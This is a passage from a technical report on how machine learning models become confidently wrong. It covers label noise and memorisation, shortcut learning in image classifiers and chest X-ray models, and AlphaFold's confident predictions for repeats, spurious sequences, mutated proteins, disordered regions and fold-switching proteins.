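A network does most of its fitting of wrong labels after it has learned the features that images in a class share, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose researchers replace 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset at random. A tenth of the replacements will be right by chance, so 64% of dog photographs will still be labelled "dog" and 4% will have each of the other nine labels. Each training step averages the corrections from many images, so for features that dogs share, the push towards "dog" is 16 times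 as strong as the push towards any other class. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to find details that distinguish individual photographs.

Stopping training early can therefore keep the network from learning some of the noise. It does little to stop it learning the sofa pattern. That pattern is as regular as anything else in the dataset, and the network may learn it just as early.

Ordinary datasets have far fewer wrong labels than the datasets in these experiments. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Wrong labels also distort counts of confident errors. If a classifier identifies a fox correctly with 99% confidence but the label is "dog", the test counts the correct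 answer as a confident error.

### Why fitting noise need not ruin accuracy

A model can sometimes fit every wrong answer in its training data and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. The mathematics is clearest for a linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Suppose the answer depends on a few strong features, and the model has learned this relationship. Another p weak features are unrelated to the answer, and each of the n training answers includes a random error with variance σ².

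If p is larger than n, the weak features can reproduce all n errors exactly, and many sets of weights will do it. Take the set with the smallest total squared size. When the weak features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the squared error that these weights add on a new input is, on average,

σ² n / (p − n − 1).

With 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak features, fitting the errors in the training answers adds an error on new inputs of only about 1% of σ², the variance of those training errors. The weak features' many small contributions add up to exactly the error in the answer on a training input, but on a new input their signs are random and they mostly cancel. With 1,100 weak features, the weights have to be much larger, and the added error is about ten times σ².

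Benign overfitting therefore needs many more weak features than training examples. The weak features must also have fairly similar variances, because otherwise a few of them account for most of the fit. The real relationship must lie mainly in the strong features, since a preference for small weights would lose most of a relationship spread over the weak ones. Bartlett, Long and colleagues made these conditions precise for linear models in *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020). The training method must also choose small weights. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, does so for linear models, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

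It is less clear how far this applies to deep image classifiers. As Zhang and colleagues randomised a larger share of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily. A network with good average accuracy can also still be wrong on inputs close to a mislabelled example. If it has fitted a fox photograph labelled "dog", it will classify that photograph as a dog with high confidence, and it may do the same for another frame from the same camera.

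### Why confidence keeps rising after accuracy stops

The usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, rewards higher confidence even when every training answer is already correct. With two classes, the penalty for an image whose correct class leads by a logit gap of g is

log(1 + exp(−g)).

Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, it can still lower its penalty by scaling up all its logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. With two classes, doubling the gap between the correct and incorrect logits from 3 to 6 raises confidence from 95.3% to 99.8% and cuts the penalty from 0.049 to 0.0025. Accuracy does not change, but the penalty never reaches zero, so training still moves the weights in the direction that widens the gap.

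The same scaling affects new images that the network gets wrong. If the wrong class's logit is 3 higher than the correct one's, doubling the logits makes the network 99.8% confident in the wrong answer, and the penalty on that image doubles from about 3 to 6. Training doesn't correct this because these images aren't in the training set. Penalizing large weights or stopping training early limits how much the logits grow. Without these limits, a network like the Inception model in the table can approach 100% confidence on its training images while getting 14% of test images wrong.

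### Memorising single examples

To measure how much a network depends on one training example, researchers compare networks trained with and without it. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) uses a score that Vitaly Feldman proposed for an image x with label y:

mem(x, y) = P(correct with the example in training) − P(correct without it).

If networks label an image of a hairless cat correctly 95% of the time when it was in their training data and 10% of the time when it was not, the image's score is the difference, 0.85. Retraining for every image would take far too long, so *Anatomy of a failure* leaves out only the hardest 5% of examples, which are the most likely to have high scores. *APEX* (2026) notes that images with high scores tend to be atypical or difficult.

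Feldman uses "memorisation" more broadly than this report, which applies it only when the new input calls for a different answer from the one learned. Learning the only hairless cat in the training data may help a network recognise another. But if that cat was mislabelled, the network may give a similar new image the same wrong label.

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, adapted the memorisation score to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They put wrong captions on 500 of 5,000 image–caption pairs and compared a model trained on the 5,000 pairs with one that never saw them. The average score was 0.586 for the wrongly captioned pairs and 0.440 for the rest. Removing the most memorised pairs improved the model's performance on other tasks, whereas earlier studies had found that reducing memorisation made ordinary classifiers worse. Wang and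 colleagues mainly used a small dataset of captioned photographs, so the benefit may differ for models trained on billions of web images.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied patterns that hold across a whole dataset but mean nothing to people. They say a classifier "overinterprets" an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts of the image that show nothing recognisable.

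To find such parts, they looked for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence above a threshold, such as 99%, when an average value replaces all the others. The search masks each remaining pixel in turn, measures the network's confidence, and permanently removes the pixel whose masking lowers confidence least. It then repeats the process with the rest. The pixels that remain longest form the subset.

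A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a full search takes about 525,000 runs of the network. An ImageNet image would take billions. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues ranked all the pixels at once and removed them in batches, using the network's gradient to estimate how much each pixel affects confidence. The resulting subsets still meet the threshold but may be larger than necessary.

On CIFAR-10, classifiers could reach 99% confidence from less than 5% of an image on average. On ImageNet, an Inception network needed an average of 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence. The chosen pixels often lay near the edges, away from the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table behind it, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

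Carter and colleagues then kept only the best 5% of pixels (about 51) in every CIFAR-10 image and set the rest to zero. The table gives test accuracy.

| Network | Full images | Same network, chosen 5% | New networks trained on chosen 5% | New networks trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

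The original networks were on average 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident on the chosen pixels than on the full images. Four people who tried to classify 100 images showing only the chosen pixels got 19% right, compared with about 94% for people looking at full images. The four did better when more pixels were visible.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the signal lies in the datasets as well as in the networks. New networks trained on only the pixels that the original networks had chosen did almost as well on test images as networks trained on full images, even when a different type of network had chosen the pixels. On ImageNet, a new Inception network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the original on full images. If the pixels were meaningless and the original networks merely overconfident about them, the new networks should have failed.

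These figures probably overstate how much information the pixels hold on their own. The original network had access to the whole image when the search chose the pixels, so their positions can reveal that network's prediction, and a new network can learn to read it from them. Carter and colleagues based the search on the predicted class rather than the true one, so the true label can't leak this way, but the prediction still can. Random pixels avoid this problem. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels still classified just over 50% of images correctly, five times the rate of guessing, so CIFAR-10 does contain a good deal of signal that doesn't depend on a recognisable object.

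A normal held-out test cannot reveal that a network has learned an accidental pattern, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images. A network that has fitted random label errors may do worse on the test images because those errors do not recur there. But bamboo surrounds the pandas in both sets, so a network that detects bamboo passes the test. It makes mistakes when the pattern appears without the object or the object without the pattern, as with the detector that reported birds in green scenes that had none.

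A small sufficient subset is a partial warning that the network has misclassified an image. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images. Averaging several networks made the subsets larger and improved accuracy. Randomly dropping 20% of the pixels in training and testing also made the subsets larger. Dropping pixels lowered ResNet20's accuracy on ordinary test images from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images from 69.4% to 75.5%.

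### Hospital and scanner cues in chest X-rays

Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Chest X-rays are a well-studied case because hospitals differ in their equipment and patients. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

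A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gave 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each source separately, its AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images.

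The network had many cues for telling the hospitals apart. A second network, trained to identify the source of an image, was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most other regions of an NIH image were also enough to identify its source. Another network made no errors in identifying whether a Mount Sinai image came from the wards or the emergency department. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with inverted brightness.

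To test whether networks used these differences, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with the same size and overall pneumonia rate, varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
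| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on internal tests, but its results in Indiana were worse than with balanced data. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the individual results there are imprecise. Some of the natural difference between hospitals may also come from labelling, because the software that read the Mount Sinai reports counted an image as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

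COVID-19 datasets created an even stronger shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied a common practice of taking all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one Spanish region, expecting fewer shortcuts. Models trained on the two datasets had internal AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995, but external AUROCs of only 0.76 and 0.70. Simpler models showed the same gap.

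They then swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, also raised the estimate.

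Testing at another hospital exposes many of these shortcuts but can miss those that hospitals share. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so either could serve as a shortcut there too.

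The performance gap between hospitals has persisted with newer networks. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several designs on four public datasets. The best internal AUROCs ranged from 0.848 to 0.944, but performance fell significantly on the other datasets. The largest drops were in a measure that depends partly on how common each disease is, so differences between patient populations may explain some of these drops.

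### Larger models and larger datasets

Making vision models larger has not reliably removed shortcuts, although more and better-filtered training data seems to help. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, with up to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to classify a car as a city or country type when the background and a nearby object could both be misleading. The researchers scored each model on the combination of car, background and object that it handled worst.

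Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with this worst-case score. The amount of training data had a correlation of 0.41 with the worst-case score. In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger models averaged 2.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the car test, though car test scores rose about as often as they fell. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86%, 74% and 31% on the car test.

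Filtering training data may matter more than the size of the dataset. Models trained on a filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the car test, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a similarly large unfiltered set. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the two averages cover different models, so other design choices may contribute. Another limitation is that the car images are artificial composites.

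Some shortcuts are invisible to people, which makes them hard to filter out. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in pixels. These traces correlate with content because people photograph different subjects in different ways. Football pictures, for example, tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of land for sale. The link between compression and class was slightly stronger in the larger ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, than in the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. Models trained on the larger set were also more sensitive to the traces, although their training differed in other small ways.

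In a controlled experiment, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its images used that setting. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, a ResNet-50 did better on test images with the same link and worse on the original test images. A researcher who had only the linked test images would have mistaken the network's reliance on compression for an improvement.

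General-purpose models that answer questions about images also use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models often relied on these patterns, though newer models may do better.

Repairing a trained network is difficult because the shortcut is spread across its layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that early layers mostly encode the misleading feature, while later layers mostly lose the useful ones. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly altering colours, blurring training images and converting some to greyscale greatly reduced sensitivity to the invisible traces left by both cameras and compression.

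## Confident protein structures for sequences that should not fold

AlphaFold 2 returns a full set of coordinates for any string of amino acids, much as a classifier trained on dogs, foxes and cats assigns one of those labels to a picture of a kettle. The experimental structures it learned from came from proteins that fold well enough for researchers to solve them, so it had little training on sequences that do not fold. Researchers have tested its confidence score, pLDDT, on scrambled repeats, on "proteins" that exist only because of database errors, and on real proteins with a few residues changed.

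### Random repeats that fold into coils

*AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* (Pratt, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) starts with mucin 22, a human protein with a highly repetitive sequence. In the public AlphaFold database, the repetitive region forms a β-solenoid with an average pLDDT of 77.6. The researchers scrambled the repeat into a meaningless 20-residue unit and joined ten copies. AlphaFold 2 again predicted a β-solenoid, and the average pLDDT rose to 90.3.

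In a β-solenoid, the chain winds like wire on a spool. Each turn contains β-strands, which are nearly straight stretches of chain, joined by tight bends. Hydrogen bonds hold together strands in neighbouring turns, which lie side by side about 5 Å apart. If the sequence repeats exactly once per turn, every residue sits above its own copy in the turn below. The scrambled mucin unit contains one glutamic acid, and the predicted structure stacks the copies in a column inside the coil. Glutamic acid usually carries a negative charge, so the copies should repel one another. Stable natural proteins rarely contain such a stack without positive charges to offset it.

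To see how common the problem was, Pratt and colleagues made 78 artificial sequences, each consisting of ten copies of a random repeat unit. They used three units of each length from 5 to 30 residues. AlphaFold 2 predicted β-solenoids for 32 of the 78 sequences (41%), six of them with an average pLDDT above 90. The rate for random repeats in general is probably lower, because a third of the sequences contained only amino acids that favour β-strands.

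They checked the 32 solenoids with Verify3D, a program that scores how well each amino acid suits its surroundings. The score is based on whether the position is buried or exposed, how polar the neighbourhood is and the local shape of the chain, compared with what is usual in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Twenty of the 32 scored below 0.1, the threshold for plausibility, and 16 of those 20 had a pLDDT above 70.

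The threshold is rough. Pratt and colleagues chose it because seven real β-solenoids with very regular repeats all scored above 0.1, but three of them failed Verify3D's own pass mark. Averaging also hides local faults. One model with a pLDDT of 82 passed even though it had several charged residues packed inside, including a stack of lysines that collided with neighbouring histidines. Another, with a pLDDT of 83.5, had overlapping atoms and several water-repelling residues exposed to water on its surface.

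AlphaFold 2 normally produces five models of each sequence. For one 140-residue repeat, the top model was a β-solenoid with a pLDDT of 91.9, and the second was a single long α-helix (a tight spiral) with a pLDDT of 87.2. The root-mean-square distance between them was 56 Å. Much of that distance comes from their different lengths, since a 140-residue helix is about 210 Å long and a ten-turn solenoid only about 50 Å. Pratt and colleagues think the two predictions are more likely to contradict each other than to show a protein that switches between folds, as the prion protein does.

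Pratt and colleagues also ran molecular dynamics simulations, which calculate the forces on every atom and follow the resulting motion, on two confident models with stacked negative charges. For comparison, they simulated a natural β-solenoid from a crystal structure. Over one simulated microsecond, the natural protein stayed stable. The model with stacked glutamic acids twisted but did not fully unfold, perhaps because stacks of ring-shaped side chains held it together. The model with stacked aspartic acids began to unfold around the charges and bent along its length. Both models came from an earlier batch and were chosen for their charge stacks, so the simulations can't be used to estimate how many of the 32 solenoids would be unstable.

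Nobody has made these artificial proteins in a laboratory, so the evidence that they do not fold this way comes from other software. A program that predicts disorder from sequence gave eight of the 32 an average disorder probability of about 0.5 or more, and seven of those eight had a pLDDT above 70. Pratt and colleagues also ran all 78 sequences through three other structure predictors.

| Predictor | β-solenoids among 78 sequences | Mean pLDDT of the solenoids |
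|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 32 | 76.7 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 44 | 60.9 |
| ESMFold | 25 | 54.7 |
| RoseTTAFold All-Atom | 8 | 56 |

AlphaFold 3 predicted solenoids more often than AlphaFold 2 but with much lower confidence. Only two of its solenoids had a pLDDT above 80, compared with 16 of AlphaFold 2's. A user who discards predictions below the common cutoff of 70 would therefore reject many more of AlphaFold 3's solenoids than AlphaFold 2's.

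### Did calcium-binding proteins mislead the model?

Some real β-solenoids contain columns of negative charge. Certain antifreeze proteins stack acidic residues inside the coil and hold calcium ions there, whose positive charge cancels the repulsion between them. AlphaFold 2 cannot represent ions, yet it often predicts the shape of a binding site correctly with the ion missing. Pratt and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from such proteins that stacked acids are acceptable in a solenoid.

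This would be a shortcut like those that image classifiers learn, with the acid stack as a proxy for a calcium site. But when Pratt and colleagues tried to place calcium ions next to the stacked acids, the ions collided with other parts of the protein, and the team found no favourable binding site. If AlphaFold 2 learned the pattern from calcium-binding proteins, it learned the stack without the geometry needed to bind calcium. The explanation also does not account for the overlapping atoms, the exposed water-repelling residues or the stacked lysines, which are positively charged and would repel calcium.

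Chance resemblance to real proteins explains little more. All 78 sequences had at least one match in a large sequence database, but only three matched anything in the PDB. One repeat, TGGDF, resembled a natural family of β-solenoids. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom predicted that family's structure for it, but AlphaFold 2 did not.

It is unclear how far the problem extends to natural proteins. For four natural families of β-solenoids, all four predictors agreed on structure and confidence, so those predictions are probably right. The repeats in these families have diverged during evolution, unlike the artificial ones. Perfect repetition does not always raise confidence. Mucin 1 contains the same 20 residues twelve times in a row, but AlphaFold 2's confidence in its structure is low. The predicted structure of Mucin 22 remains doubtful. AlphaFold 3 was less confident than AlphaFold 2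 about the whole protein, but both confidently predicted a solenoid for a 249-residue fragment that the other two predictors left largely disordered.

### Proteins that exist only in databases

Most entries in protein databases come from software that scans DNA for stretches that could encode a protein. Sometimes the software picks a stretch that no cell translates, such as a gene for a working RNA molecule or the opposite strand of a real gene. In *Folding the unfoldable*, Monzon, Haft and Bateman (2022) ran AlphaFold 2 on one sequence from each of the 250 families in AntiFam, a collection of these spurious proteins.

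Among the 131 sequences shorter than 100 residues, 17 had an average pLDDT above 70 and six reached 80 or more. All six were single α-helices. Confidence was also higher for shorter random sequences. The five models of each confident helix matched very closely, often down to the orientation of the side chains.

These helices may not be errors. A separate program that predicts local structure also predicted helices for three of the six sequences, and laboratory work suggests that random sequences can form them. A lone helix is also easy to predict correctly, because a short chain has few possible arrangements. A high pLDDT may correctly indicate that the sequence would form a helix if a cell made it, but it is not evidence that any cell makes the sequence.

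Only one of the supposedly spurious sequences longer than 100 residues had an average pLDDT over 70. AlphaFold 2 was probably right about it, because the sequence appears to be a real protein that was mislabeled. Related sequences had kept a similar length and the chemical character of most positions, and a published experiment had detected the gene's activity. Monzon and colleagues moved the sequence's family to a database of real proteins.

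In *Folding the unfoldable 2*, Orr and Bateman (2026) repeated the test with two newer predictors. They used 763 spurious sequences and real and random sequences of similar lengths. The table gives average pLDDT.

| Sequences | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | ESMFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real proteins | 85.5 | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| Spurious, all lengths | 57.4 | 65.2 | 39.8 |
| Spurious, 50 residues or fewer | 71.2 | 80.7 | 56.3 |
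| Random | 54.0 | 55.1 | 42.0 |

AlphaFold 3 was the most confident of the three on short spurious sequences, so its lower confidence on artificial solenoids does not extend to every sequence without a natural fold. ESMFold also reports lower confidence on real proteins, which accounts for some of its low scores on solenoids. AlphaFold 3 is usually more confident than AlphaFold 2 on real proteins, so a difference in scale cannot explain why it was less confident than AlphaFold 2 on solenoids.

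Both AlphaFold models gave spurious sequences higher confidence scores than random ones. Orr and Bateman suggest this is because both models search databases for related sequences, and the databases contain other spurious sequences from the same families. These sequences would fill the alignment as real relatives do and raise the scores.

For sequences longer than 100 residues, a real protein had a higher pLDDT than a spurious one more than 90% of the time with all three predictors. Below about 60 residues the scores overlapped heavily. The overall accuracy score, pTM, is lower for very short sequences, but mostly because of its formula. Orr and Bateman approximate it from the predicted aligned error (PAE) for each pair of residues i and j in a chain of N residues:

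pTM = maxᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ / d₀)²), where d₀ = 1.24 ∛(max(N, 19) − 15) − 1.8.

The distance d₀ sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. It is 3.65 Å for a chain of 100 residues but only 0.17 Å for one of 19. If the expected error is 1 Å for every pair, the longer chain scores 0.93 and the shorter one 0.03. A low pTM for a 19-residue helix therefore does not mean that the model has low confidence in the helix.

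### Changing a few residues

Proteins with similar sequences usually have similar structures, so changing a few residues should rarely alter a prediction much. Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust*, tested this on RoseTTAFold, a rival of AlphaFold 2. They searched for small sequence changes that would move the predicted structure as far as possible. The changes they found shifted the predictions by 0.119 Å to 34.162 Å, depending on the protein.

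Several of the same researchers then tested AlphaFold 2. Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, changed at most five residues in each of 111 proteins connected with COVID-19. They also limited how unusual the changes could be, using BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. With B for an entry in the table, the distance between an original sequence s and an altered sequence s′ is

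D = Σᵢ (B(sᵢ, sᵢ) − B(sᵢ, s′ᵢ)).

Replacing leucine with the similar isoleucine adds 4 − 2 = 2, while replacing tryptophan with glycine adds 11 − (−2) = 13. Alkhouri and colleagues allowed a total of 20. They tried 20 random variants of each protein and kept the one whose predicted structure changed most. The RMSD between the predictions for the original and altered sequences averaged 14.78 Å, but pLDDT hardly changed. The table shows five of the proteins.

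| Protein | Residues | RMSD | Average pLDDT, original | Average pLDDT, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA-A | 365 | 6.2 Å | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| MyD88 | 296 | 8.8 Å | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| ORF3a | 274 | 13.0 Å | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| SGTA | 313 | 14.4 Å | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Syntaxin-17 | 302 | 22.3 Å | 69.2 | 69.3 |

These shifts are weaker evidence of error than they seem, because Alkhouri and colleagues compared two predictions with each other and not with experiments. Movement of a tail or hinge can also produce a large RMSD, and the results fit that explanation. Cyclophilin A, a compact protein, moved by only 0.96 Å, whereas HIF-1α, much of which is disordered, moved by 41 Å. AlphaFold 2 does not place disordered tails with confidence, and PAE is meant to show when a hinge's position is uncertain.

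Alkhouri and colleagues also measured the share of residues that stayed within set distances of their original positions, and found it generally low even for residues with high pLDDT. But that measure depends on a single alignment of the two structures, so if one domain moves relative to another, it can fall for well-predicted residues too. *AF2-Mutation* (2023) avoids this by using the local distance difference test. It describes sequences that differ from proteins in the CASP14 contest at only three positions, through replacements, insertions and deletions. AlphaFold 2 predicts substantially different structures for them.

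High confidence does not mean that a model has predicted a mutation's effect accurately. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared the deformation that AlphaFold 3 predicted at mutated positions with the deformation observed in experiments. The correlation was about the same at every level of pLDDT, and keeping only structures with a pLDDT of 90 or more did not improve the predictions.

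### What AlphaFold 2 draws when it is unsure

AlphaFold 2 gives most sequences without a stable fold a low pLDDT, and the structures it predicts for them often look wrong too. Williams and colleagues sorted predicted residues by pLDDT and two other checks. They counted contacts with other parts of the protein, since a folded chain packs against itself, and looked for bond angles and backbone shapes that rarely or never occur in real proteins.

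| Type of prediction | pLDDT | Packing | Geometry errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 70 or more | high | not used |
| Unpacked, high pLDDT | 70 or more | low | not used |
| Near-predictive | below 70 | high | few |
| Pseudostructure | below 70 | low | few |
| Barbed wire | below 70 | low | many |
| Unphysical | below 70 | high | many |

Barbed wire, the wide loops with impossible bond angles, usually has a pLDDT of about 35 in human proteins. Pseudostructure looks more like protein. It includes stretched helices with weak or missing hydrogen bonds and unpaired β-strands. Its pLDDT ranges from 20 to 70, so no cutoff separates it from the other types. In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 nonsense sequences and ordinary text, and it tended to produce pseudostructure rather than barbed wire. Randomness alone therefore does not seem to cause barbed wire.

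Near-predictive regions look like ordinary folded protein, and some are nearly correct. For example, parts of the human protein complex eukaryotic translation initiation factor 3 had low or very low pLDDT but aligned very well with the experimental structure. It is hard to say how typical this is, because Williams and colleagues found 551 human proteins with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 had an experimental structure that covered much of their low-confidence sequence. Many of the others may fold only when they bind a partner, which would make them hard to study on their own.

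Barbed wire provides a second warning that does not depend on pLDDT. A biologist can see that the coordinates are meaningless, and standard validation software flags the geometry automatically. The same checks can identify near-predictive regions that a pLDDT cutoff of 70 would discard. They are much less useful for detecting a confident β-solenoid, because it has regular strands and tight packing like a real protein.

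### Why AlphaFold 3 draws helices instead

AlphaFold 3's step-by-step removal of noise tends to turn uncertainty into a definite shape. Suppose an atom's true position is equally likely to be −1 or +1. Someone adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ, and the network must guess the true position from the noisy position x. The guess with the smallest average squared error is

tanh(x / σ²),

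where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1. If x is 0.5 and σ is 3, the best guess is 0.06, which is close to the midpoint and commits to neither position. If σ is 0.3, the best guess for the same x is almost exactly 1. As the noise shrinks, a slight lean to one side becomes a firm choice. A different random start could have led just as firmly to −1.

The same thing happens with a disordered region, which has many more than two possible shapes. Experimental structures also give the network few examples of disorder, because experiments cannot locate disordered residues and PDB entries usually leave them out. Helices are among the most common local shapes in the residues that remain.

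Abramson and colleagues tried to correct this by adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes, to the training data. In those predictions, disordered regions usually appear as long, extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to produce similar loops. AlphaFold 3 also ranks samples higher when more of their surface is exposed to water, which penalises compact shapes in disordered regions. Abramson and colleagues report that the added training data greatly reduced false structure but did not eliminate it.

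AlphaFold 3's developers in effect trained it to copy how its predecessor's failures look. The network therefore learned to represent disorder as loops, and it can fail to do so for an unfamiliar sequence. Pratt and colleagues show that, for one repeat, AlphaFold 2 predicted a β-solenoid with high confidence, ESMFold predicted a disordered chain and AlphaFold 3 predicted a long helix.

### How often AlphaFold 3 invents order

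EMBL-EBI describes false structure in disordered regions as quite rare, whereas Gopalan and Narayanan classed 22% of residues in their 72 largely disordered proteins as hallucinations. The two estimates cover mostly different errors. Gopalan and Narayanan treated any residue with a pLDDT below 70 as a prediction of disorder, so they counted a false helix with a pLDDT of 40, the typical case EMBL-EBI describes, as a correct prediction.

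Their 22% also includes both ordered residues with too little confidence and disordered residues with too much. Only the disordered ones can be confident errors, and Gopalan and Narayanan don't report them separately. Another 10% of residues, which they left out of the 22%, can switch between disorder and order and also had high confidence. The share of residues that were disordered in experiments but had high confidence is therefore between 10% and 32%.

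Results for individual proteins show that disordered residues do get high confidence. In five of the 72 proteins, including the von Hippel–Lindau tumour suppressor, more than 70% of residues counted as hallucinations. Gopalan and Narayanan selected only proteins with more than 75% disordered residues, so ordered residues with low confidence make up less than 25% of each protein. The other hallucinations, more than 45% of the residues in each of the five, must be disordered residues with high confidence.

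Even for some of these proteins, AlphaFold 3 may have predicted a real bound or assembled state, though that would still mislead someone who wanted the structure of the protein alone. The von Hippel–Lindau protein folds when it binds its partners, and crystal structures of the complex have been public since 1999. Two of the other proteins, FapB and FapC, form ordered fibres. For 45 of the 72 proteins, the database of experimental results had no annotation about changes between disorder and order, so confident structure in their disordered regions was counted in the 22% by default.

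For single chains, AlphaFold 3's pLDDT is a fairly reliable sign of disorder. It has a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.693, similar to AlphaFold 2's. This measure uses the numbers of correct and incorrect calls in both directions. With TP and TN for disordered and ordered residues called correctly, and FP and FN for residues wrongly called disordered and wrongly called ordered, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

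A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If half the residues were disordered and both kinds of mistake were equally common, 0.693 would mean that about 85% of the classifications were right. The other 15% would again be a mixture of ordered residues predicted with too little confidence and disordered residues predicted with too much.

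## Recall of training structures in place of the correct structure

A fold-switching protein has one sequence but two stable folds. For example, one end of the E. coli protein RfaH is a bundle of helices that refolds into a sheet of β-strands when RfaH binds to the machinery that copies genes. Proteins like this are a good test of what a structure predictor has learned. If it has learned what makes a fold stable, it should find both folds even if only one was in its training data, but if it mostly matches sequences to its training structures, it should miss the folds that were not there.

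### Two folds from one sequence

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tried to predict both folds of 92 fold-switching proteins. They used AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and two methods that alter the multiple sequence alignment to bring out less common folds. SPEACH_AF replaces selected columns of the alignment with alanine to hide the evidence for the usual fold. AF-cluster sorts the aligned sequences into small groups of close relatives and runs AlphaFold 2 on each group. They counted a protein as a success if each of its two folds had at least one matching predicted structure, with a TM-score above 0.6 over the part that switches.

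| Method | Proteins with both folds found, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF | 7 |
| AF-cluster | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

The combined success rate was 35%, even though the test was lenient. More than 280,000 models were generated, about 3,000 per protein, and one match to each fold counted as a success. Both folds of every protein were in the training data of OpenFold, a public re-creation of AlphaFold 2, so AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on them too.

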